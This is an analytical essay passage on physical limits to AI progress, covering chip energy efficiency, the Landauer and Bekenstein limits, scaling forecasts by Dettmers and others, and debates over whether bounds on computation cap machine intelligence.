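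His case against better chips is mainly about moving data. Arithmetic takes less energy as transistors shrink, but data must still travel from memory, and larger memories are further away and slower. He says that designers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second, but that memory could not supply data fast enough to make that speed useful. Measurements collected by Ho and colleagues support the concern. A 16-bit FLOP takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), while fetching a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as one operation on it.

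Dettmers also claims that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Because he thinks steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, he concluded in December 2025 that scaling had one or perhaps two years left.

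The claim about 2018 does not match what buyers got for their money. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 49% a year, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected about 27%. Over 15 years, growth of 49% a year would mean a 400-fold improvement instead of their 38-fold, but three years of data are a weak basis for extrapolating that far.

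Dettmers could answer that these gains came from the one-off features he lists, but that would make his claim about the future harder to test. There is little sign yet that improvement has stopped. S&P Global reports that Nvidia began sending customers samples of its next platform, Vera Rubin, in February 2026, and that Nvidia and AMD have both moved from a new generation every two years to one every year. The computer scientist Dan Fu argued against Dettmers in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) that software still leaves much of existing chips' performance unused.

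### The barrier forecasts in late 2026

Krauss's 120-year forecast runs until 2135, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's until 2043, and the later of Dettmers's two deadlines is the end of 2027. It is too early to call any of them wrong, but their premises can already be checked. AI systems in late 2026 write software, prove new theorems and answer questions on almost any subject. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, less than 1/300 of the power Krauss thought one mind would need.

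Energy use per task differs even more from these forecasts. Epoch AI reports that a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, which is 10,000 joules for a 1,000-watt oven. The gigawatt machine that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined would use 10,000 joules in ten microseconds, while a human brain would take just over eight minutes. A query that saves someone ten minutes of thought therefore uses less energy than the person's brain would have used in that time.

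This comparison leaves out training. The final version of Grok 4, released in 2025, took as much energy to train as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Epoch AI, and companies use many times more computation on experiments. But a company trains a model once, then uses it for a vast number of queries. The comparison also leaves out the kinds of work that chatbots can't do, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required much more than good answers to questions. Still, the comparison makes their concession look right, because useful mental work can take far less computation than they attributed to a brain.

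The evidence so far is against Dettmers's prediction of a slowdown. Since September 2024, the best models' score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, more than twice the rate for earlier kinds of model. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The score rises in a straight line while computation multiplies, which is what Dettmers means by linear progress from exponential resources. His mistake, at least up to late 2026, was to expect the resources to run out sooner.

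He also defines AGI as including physical work, which he expects robots to do only in limited settings, so progress in software alone can't prove him wrong. He does consider AI useful. In January 2026 he wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from thoughts he had dictated.

### How much better conventional chips can get

Other forecasters use physical limits to measure how much room for improvement is left. For the kind of chip in use today, the most careful estimate is the one by Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and MIT. They add the energy used to switch transistors to the energy used to charge the wires between them:

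E = N(Q + CLV²)

N is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, Q is the energy each switch uses, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire per switch and V is the voltage. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers, the lowest precision that seems practical for AI, and chose a range for each quantity:

- N is 30 to 3,000. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, but a real chip also needs circuits to control it.
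- Q is 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules.
- C is between a tenth of today's value and today's value, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.
- L is 12.5 to 190 nanometres, compared with about 240 today.
- V is 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

With middle values for all inputs, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. A simulation that drew values at random from the input ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. The circuitry for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy as the 4-bit operations in this estimate. This puts the limit at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

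The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the remaining room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. It may also understate the energy needed to move data, since it assumes all wires are as short as those inside an arithmetic unit. It excludes reversible logic, light signals between chips and designs that compute inside memory, any of which might be more efficient.

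Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. In 2023 an H100 chip sold for about $30,000, and running it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000. A limit on energy efficiency will start to determine the price of computing only when chips become much cheaper.

### Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's estimate of the room left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, examined how far AI could go once it began to improve itself. They call their paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note. They estimated how much AI could multiply effective compute by improving software, by designing better chips and by building more chips, with a separate estimate for each. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

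For chip design they used the Landauer limit:

1. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits.
2. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and gives out one erases at least eight bits. With a small allowance for intermediate steps, they rounded this to ten.
3. The maximum is therefore 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J.
4. Chips in early 2025 could do about 10^13 FLOP/J, so there is room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

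Only about two of those orders of magnitude are possible with current chip technology, based on Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold improvement, which Davidson and colleagues cite. The two calculations start from different chips, but the gain is still about two orders of magnitude from Davidson and colleagues' starting figure. At 8-bit precision, Epoch AI's limit is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, which is 120 times that figure.

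The other four and a half orders of magnitude require hardware that nobody has built, and ten erasures per FLOP is close to the lowest number that logic allows. At 512 erasures, the worst case for a standard 8-bit multiplier, the maximum falls to 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP/J, which leaves room for 4.8 orders of magnitude of improvement. At one erasure for each of 3,000 transistors, the room for improvement falls to 4 orders of magnitude. They note that reversible computing would raise the limit again.

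New hardware also takes a long time to arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that six major transistor improvements each took 12 to 40 years to get from first prototype to mass production. The research might go faster if AI did it, but factories would still have to be built and tested.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy the economy captures by another 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which they round down to five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add nine more orders of magnitude.

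AI has already used some of this room. The 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 would use almost 0.9% of the world's electricity if it ran continuously, so the remaining increase is closer to 30-fold than a hundredfold. Heat may also limit growth. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect the Earth's capacity to shed heat to become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, although they exempt solar power because it redirects energy that already reaches the planet.

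### How the brain enters the software estimate

The largest part of the total, about 13 orders of magnitude, comes from software and depends little on physics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would do in 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. They expected a future model, GPT-6, to take 10^29 FLOP to train. If its computations were as useful as the brain's, people would learn 100,000 times more efficiently than the model, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

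They then argued that the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, and evolution had to build the brain out of cells by blind search. They estimated that these factors add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The figure for GPT-6 matters as much as the one for the brain. Epoch AI says that if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would take 400 million years to train a frontier model, which comes to about 10^26 FLOP. If a model trained with that much computation could match a person, the gap between machine and human learning would shrink from five orders of magnitude to two, and the midpoint for software would fall to ten.

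A higher estimate of the brain's computing speed means that machines need more power to match it. It also makes human learning appear less efficient, which leaves less room for software to improve. The table shows the effect of changing the brain's speed, with chips at 10^13 FLOP/J and the other assumptions of Davidson and colleagues unchanged.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Power to match it | Lifetime of learning (FLOP) | Room for better software (orders of magnitude, midpoint) |
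|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 watt | 10^22 | 15 |
| 10^15 | 100 watts | 10^24 | 13 |
| 10^17 | 10 kilowatts | 10^26 | 11 |
| 10^21 | 100 megawatts | 10^30 | 7 |

The last row uses the higher of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures. They too calculated that a lifetime of learning would take 10^30 FLOP, a million times more than Davidson and colleagues assumed.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that effective compute could grow by 13 orders of magnitude from software alone, 19 if chips also improve, and 24 if more chips are also built and powered from Earth. Counting 512 erasures per FLOP would lower the last two totals by less than two orders of magnitude, while the uncertainty in their software estimate spans eight orders of magnitude. Cannell had expected a slow takeoff because he saw little room for better hardware or better learning, so his main disagreement with this estimate is about software.

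### When the trend would meet each limit

Nvidia's claims imply much faster progress in energy efficiency than the 40% a year that Epoch AI finds. Axios reports that the company's Blackwell chips deliver up to 50 times more performance per watt than the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, and that Rubin should deliver up to 10 times more than Blackwell. Together, these gains would make Rubin up to 500 times as efficient as the H100, more than twice the central estimate of what conventional chips can achieve. The claims almost certainly describe complete systems on favourable tasks and include gains from software and lower precision, rather than measuring the energy used by a fixed kind of operation.

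If energy efficiency grows 40% a year, it rises tenfold in just under seven years. Starting from 10^13 FLOP/J in early 2025, chips would reach each level on the following dates.

| Level of efficiency | FLOP/J | Year reached at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, if it does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts | 5 × 10^13 | 2030 |
| Limit for conventional chips, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2039 |
| Brain, if it does 10^17 FLOP/s on 20 watts | 5 × 10^15 | 2044 |
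| Landauer limit, 3,000 erasures per FLOP | 10^17 | 2052 |
| Landauer limit, 512 erasures per FLOP | 5.9 × 10^17 | 2058 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^19 | 2069 |

The limit for conventional chips is uncertain, so they could reach it anywhere between about 2034 and 2044. The later dates assume that some new technology takes over and improves at the same rate, which is a much bigger assumption than the choice of how many bits a FLOP erases. Progress would also probably slow before reaching any of these limits.

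On current trends, electricity would become a problem sooner. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total in use grew as fast and efficiency improved by 40% a year, AI's power consumption would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach 30% of the world's present electricity use in about 2032. That is the most that Davidson and colleagues allowed before the economy had to capture more energy.

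## Whether a limit on computation is a limit on intelligence

If chips stop becoming more efficient around the middle of the century, AI might seem bound to stop becoming more intelligent at about the same time. The argument runs as follows:

1. Physics limits how many operations a machine can get from a joule.
2. The supply of energy is finite.
3. Intelligence takes operations, and each further gain takes more of them than the last.
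4. So intelligence levels off, at a height that we can estimate.

A forum user called hippke makes a version of this argument in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, based on two assumptions. The first, which hippke thinks is 90% likely, is that the Landauer limit holds and reversible computing is impractical. The second, which hippke holds with about 80% confidence, is that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing. In hippke's example, an AI with an intelligence of 200 points runs on a kilowatt, and a few more points might take ten times the power. If both assumptions are true, self-improving AI would probably stall before it reached a "singularity", a runaway rise in machine intelligence.

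### Objections to the premises

The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, so it limits operations only if each operation erases some minimum number of bits. Even for conventional computing, hippke's figure is low. According to a commenter, hippke's essay puts the minimum price of computation at 1 euro per 10^22 FLOP. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, which implies 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/J. This is almost exactly the limit Ho and colleagues estimated for today's kind of chip at 16-bit precision, and 100,000 times lower than the figure Davidson and colleagues derived from the Landauer limit. The commenter objected that the price reflects current technology, and gave less than a 1% chance that its assumptions would hold as a physical limit.

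Computation would be cheap even at that price. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, one euro would buy as much computation as it performs in about four months, and 100 euros would buy 30 years' worth.

The second premise is true, but the energy supply is very large. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI could use 300,000 times more energy on Earth alone. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the Sun is one of 200 billion stars in the galaxy. If a civilisation spread outwards at a steady speed, the volume of space it reached would grow as the cube of time, so its energy supply would keep rising for a very long time, though slowly.

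One commenter on hippke's essay argued that intelligence need not take much energy. The brain of a very intelligent 20-year-old has used only about 3 megawatt-hours since birth, so no law of physics prevents a machine from learning as much on the same energy. Hippke replied that a person starts with 700 megabytes of DNA, which took evolution millions of years and a great deal of energy to produce. The commenter answered that writing 700 megabytes takes almost no energy in principle (the Landauer limit is about 16 picojoules). Both are right, because the energy that evolution used may indicate how hard it is to discover a good design, but it does not set a minimum for running that design.

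Hippke supports the third premise mainly with facts about speed. Halving the time a calculation takes more than doubles the energy it uses, partly because some steps have to wait for others. If a twentieth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of extra processors can make it more than 20 times faster. Adding AI workers to a project has the same drawback. These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns from getting the same answer sooner, but they do not show how much the answers improve with more computation.

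Language models provide more direct evidence. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use a common formula for how prediction improves with training:

ℓ = ℓ∞ + aC^(−α)

Here C is the computation used in training, and ℓ is the average number of bits needed to encode each token (a word or part of a word) using the model's predictions, so better predictions give a lower ℓ. ℓ∞ is the part of ℓ that no amount of computation removes, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to data. If α is 0.1, ten times as much computation removes only about a fifth of the avoidable part, ℓ − ℓ∞. This supports the third premise, but Takahashi and Hayashi attribute today's diminishing returns mainly to algorithms and engineering rather than to thermodynamics.

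Better prediction also differs from greater ability. A commenter on hippke's essay noted that gorillas have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, yet a human is far more than twice as useful to an economy. The curve also moves as algorithms improve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold. Hippke reasonably expects algorithms to reach a limit eventually, but nobody knows how far away it is.

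### Why the height doesn't follow

Suppose that N is the largest number of operations physics allows, and that f(N) is the greatest intelligence N operations can produce. If f(N) is finite, intelligence has a ceiling. One commenter gave hippke a simpler argument for a ceiling, which is that nothing in a finite universe can grow to infinity. But the height of the ceiling depends on f, which nobody knows.

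Davidson and colleagues' estimates for chips and energy on Earth allow physical computing to grow by about 11.5 orders of magnitude. If ability grew as the square root of computation, it could rise 560,000-fold. If it rose by one equal step for each tenfold increase in computation, it could rise by 11 or 12 more steps. If extra computation stopped helping just above human level, ability would have almost no room left to grow. All three curves satisfy the third premise.

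In the second case, the exact physical limit may matter little. An error of a factor of 100 in the limit would add or remove only two steps. It would matter much more whether a step was the difference between two good students or between a student and Einstein. In the comments, hippke accepted that the height was unknown, writing that human IQ might be able to rise a thousandfold or might level off at 210.

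Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from a 1.5-fold gain in chip performance per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in spending and a threefold gain from better algorithms. They say it is hard to tell how this growth translates into capabilities. Capabilities will rise linearly if steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, as Dettmers believes, but exponentially if capabilities are proportional to effective compute.

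Ord questions whether "more slowly" has a definite meaning here. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about 10 to 1 of beating the other player. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about ten each time. Researchers have no agreed reason to prefer one scale to the other. For general intelligence, they don't even agree on what to measure, so the same progress can show diminishing returns on one reasonable scale and increasing returns on another.

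Whether performance has a ceiling can depend on the scale used to measure it. A system that completes 99% of its tasks correctly fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that completes 99.9% correctly fails once in 1,000. As accuracy approaches 100%, the average number of tasks between failures grows without limit. Ord uses a similar example to warn that a measure of AI can go to infinity without the system becoming infinitely intelligent.

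Past growth doesn't reveal the height of a ceiling either. A standard equation for growth that levels off at a height K is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is the ability and k sets the speed of growth. While A is a thousandth of K, the second term slows growth by only 0.1%. No realistic measurement of AI progress could detect that, so a ceiling a thousand times higher than today's level would look the same as one a million times higher.

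### Ord's kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six ceilings at which self-improving AI might level off:

- Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, can lose an unfair game, and can't predict some chaotic systems.
- Intelligence per unit of resource: the best possible hardware and algorithms would still have only so much matter and energy to work with.
- The type of hardware: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
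- The type of algorithm: the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computation compared with some other method.
- Training data: people have never written down much of what they know, so a very intelligent system might have no way to learn some skills.
- Earlier limits: the first AI in the sequence may have flaws that stop the process before it reaches any of the others.

The Landauer limit and the Bekenstein bound belong to the second kind. Hippke's price for computation belongs to the third, although the essay presents it as a consequence of the Landauer limit. A system could reach any of the other four while using a tiny fraction of the energy available to it. Ord adds that different intelligence explosions may therefore stop at different levels, and that people are wrong to assume that one would end only with a perfectly rational machine.

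Ord also separates these ceilings from limits on speed. He calls the time each round of self-improvement takes the generation time. If a round can never take less than a month and each round doubles the system's ability, ability can grow at most 4,096-fold in a year. A minimum generation time slows the rise without lowering the final level. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, because there is a limit to how quickly anyone can train a model or build a chip factory.

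### What Google DeepMind expects to matter sooner

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything. They list the Landauer limit, Bremermann's limit on speed, the Bekenstein bound and the speed of light among its constraints. The other limits they list have little to do with energy. Experiments on living things and societies take time, so a machine that thought a million times faster than a medical researcher would still have to wait to see whether the patients in a trial got better. Building things also takes time. Measurements are never perfectly precise. Some mathematical problems take too much computation even for a superintelligence, and no procedure can solve certain others.

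Genewein and colleagues caution that it is still hard to predict from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular task, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. This is a serious problem for the ceiling argument, because even someone who knew every physical constant exactly would not know whether the ceiling was above or below the level needed to cure a disease.

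They separately list bottlenecks that could slow AI's progress from human level to superintelligence. High-quality text for training may run out later this decade. The supply of money, chips, power and suitable sites may not grow fast enough, and chips may spend a growing share of their time moving data. Research may get harder as people use up the easier ideas, or neural networks may turn out to be the wrong approach. Governments may also decide to slow AI down.

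One of these bottlenecks is measurement. To improve a system, developers need to know whether a change has made it better, and nobody has a reliable test of general ability far above human level. Without one, self-improvement could stall no matter how much computing power was available.

This second list includes energy as something companies have to buy and deliver, but it does not include thermodynamics. Genewein and colleagues give possible remedies for each bottleneck, such as training on AI-generated data, and leave open which bottlenecks will prove serious.

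### Intelligence per watt

Several researchers have tried to connect energy directly to intelligence. The simplest measure, from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), is a model's accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws. The researchers used about a million questions and requests to test language models small enough to run on a personal computer. The ratio improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

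Dividing accuracy by energy instead of power changes the result to 18-fold, because newer chips also finish sooner. Accuracy is also a poor measure of intelligence at the top of the scale. The share of requests on which the best small model matched or beat a leading model rose from 23.2% to 71.3%. Since no share can exceed 100%, even a superintelligence could score only 1.4 times as high on this test as the best small model of 2025. The measure is useful for its purpose of finding out how much work personal computers could take over from data centres, but it can't locate a ceiling on intelligence.

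Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to derive a limit from physics. Intelligence, I, is a weighted sum of a system's scores on a fixed list of tasks, with each score between 0 and 1. Suppose that the system has to erase N bits in a time t, and that its hardware uses F times the Landauer limit for each. Its power is then FNkT ln 2/t. Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of erasures, or I ≤ αN, where α is a constant. Dividing power by intelligence makes N cancel:

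watts per unit of intelligence ≥ FkT ln 2/(αt)

The constant α is the most intelligence a system can get from each erased bit. It provides the link between computation and ability that the ceiling argument lacks, but Perrier assumes this link without measuring it. Perrier argues that planning loses information by merging many imagined futures into one decision and overwriting memories. But with Bennett's method, a machine could plan at great length and erase little more than its inputs and outputs. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the approach applies.

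*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that α is fixed. It studies reusable structures, such as trained weights, that let a system reach the same score with fewer erasures. Perrier calls them catalysts, by analogy with chemistry. In an idealised model of a computer searching through all possible programs, a structure that holds b bits of information about a type of problem can reduce the work by a factor of at most 2^b, apart from a constant. Twenty bits of the right information could therefore reduce it up to a millionfold. Storing the information also takes energy, so a catalyst saves energy overall only after enough uses, but the Landauer limit for 20 bits is only 6 × 10^-20 joules. A system's intelligence per erasure thus depends heavily on the information it has already stored.

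### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi measure efficiency separately for learning and control. Learning efficiency is the number of bits about a specified environment that a system newly stores in its internal state per joule of energy it uses. Control efficiency is the number of bits that a system's actions can transmit to its later observations per joule. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of 1,024 distinguishable outcomes has ten bits of control, whether or not it chooses well among them.

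The first measure has a physical limit. A system with finite memory that keeps learning must eventually erase old information to store new information. At room temperature it can therefore learn at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat, the reciprocal of the Landauer limit. The calculation has to include the energy used to prepare blank memory. Otherwise, a system could copy any amount of information into fresh memory by reversible steps, with almost no heat, and its efficiency would appear unlimited.

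They describe the resulting numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal", and illustrate this with two versions of a language model called Pythia, which have 410 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers. The larger version needs 0.45 fewer bits per token to encode a test text, which saves 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. Training it took about 4.4 × 10^9 more joules, so the gain is 0.1 bits per joule.

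The apparent room for a 10^21-fold improvement depends on the length of the text, which Takahashi and Hayashi chose. With a trillion tokens, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule, and with a long enough text they would exceed the Landauer figure without breaking any law of physics. This is possible because the score is based on bits saved in encoding a text, while the physical limit applies to bits stored in the machine. Takahashi and Hayashi offer the saving as a practical substitute because nobody can directly measure how much a language model has learned about the world.

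The room for improvement also depends on which bits one counts. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that a language model uses about 1.8 joules per token. It assumes 12 bits per token, which gives a Landauer limit of 3.4 × 10^-20 joules, so current systems use 5 × 10^19 times the minimum. It also says that each token takes around 10^12 FLOP. If each FLOP erases ten bits, the minimum rises to 3 × 10^-8 joules, and current systems use 60 million times that. The larger ratio applies to a machine that does everything between the question and the answer reversibly. Neither ratio shows how much more intelligent the answers could become.

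### A brain with finitely many states

Litowitz and colleagues cite the Bekenstein bound only to make the general point that any physical system holds a finite amount of information. The physicist Frank Tipler used the bound to argue that a powerful enough computer could reproduce a human being. His argument supports machine intelligence and relies only on the same general point.

The Bekenstein bound limits a 1.5-kilogram brain to 2.6 × 10^42 bits, and so to about 10^(7.8 × 10^41) distinguishable states. The brain's next step depends on its present state and on input from the body and senses, and that input can also vary in only finitely many distinguishable ways. A finite table could therefore list the next step for every combination of state and input, and a machine that looked up each step would behave as the brain does. Ord notes more generally in a footnote that if everything is finite,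 a look-up table can do whatever a computer can.

This argument requires only a finite number, not the actual value of a limit as the ceiling argument does, so it doesn't matter how loose the Bekenstein bound is. It does assume that everything relevant to thought is part of the brain's physical state. It also has to allow for quantum mechanics, in which a system can be in a combination of distinguishable states and behaves partly at random. The table would then have to list probabilities, rounded to some precision, and the copy would match the brain's behaviour only statistically.

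A further assumption is that computers can simulate physics. Genewein and colleagues describe this as widely accepted but disputed, since the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on new physics that no computer can simulate. Even if Penrose were right, a finite table would still exist and a computer could follow it once someone supplied it, but nobody could calculate its entries from the laws of nature.

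The argument does not show that anyone could build the machine. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, far too few to store a table with 10^(7.8 × 10^41) rows. A computer could instead calculate each step as needed, but the Bekenstein bound puts no useful limit on how much computation that would take. Estimates from neuroscience, such as Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, are much better evidence that a practical machine could match the brain. The argument also does not explain how to read the state of a living brain to copy a particular person. Philosophers disagree about whether reproducing a brain's behaviour is enough to produce a mind, so it would be unclear whether even a perfect copy was conscious.
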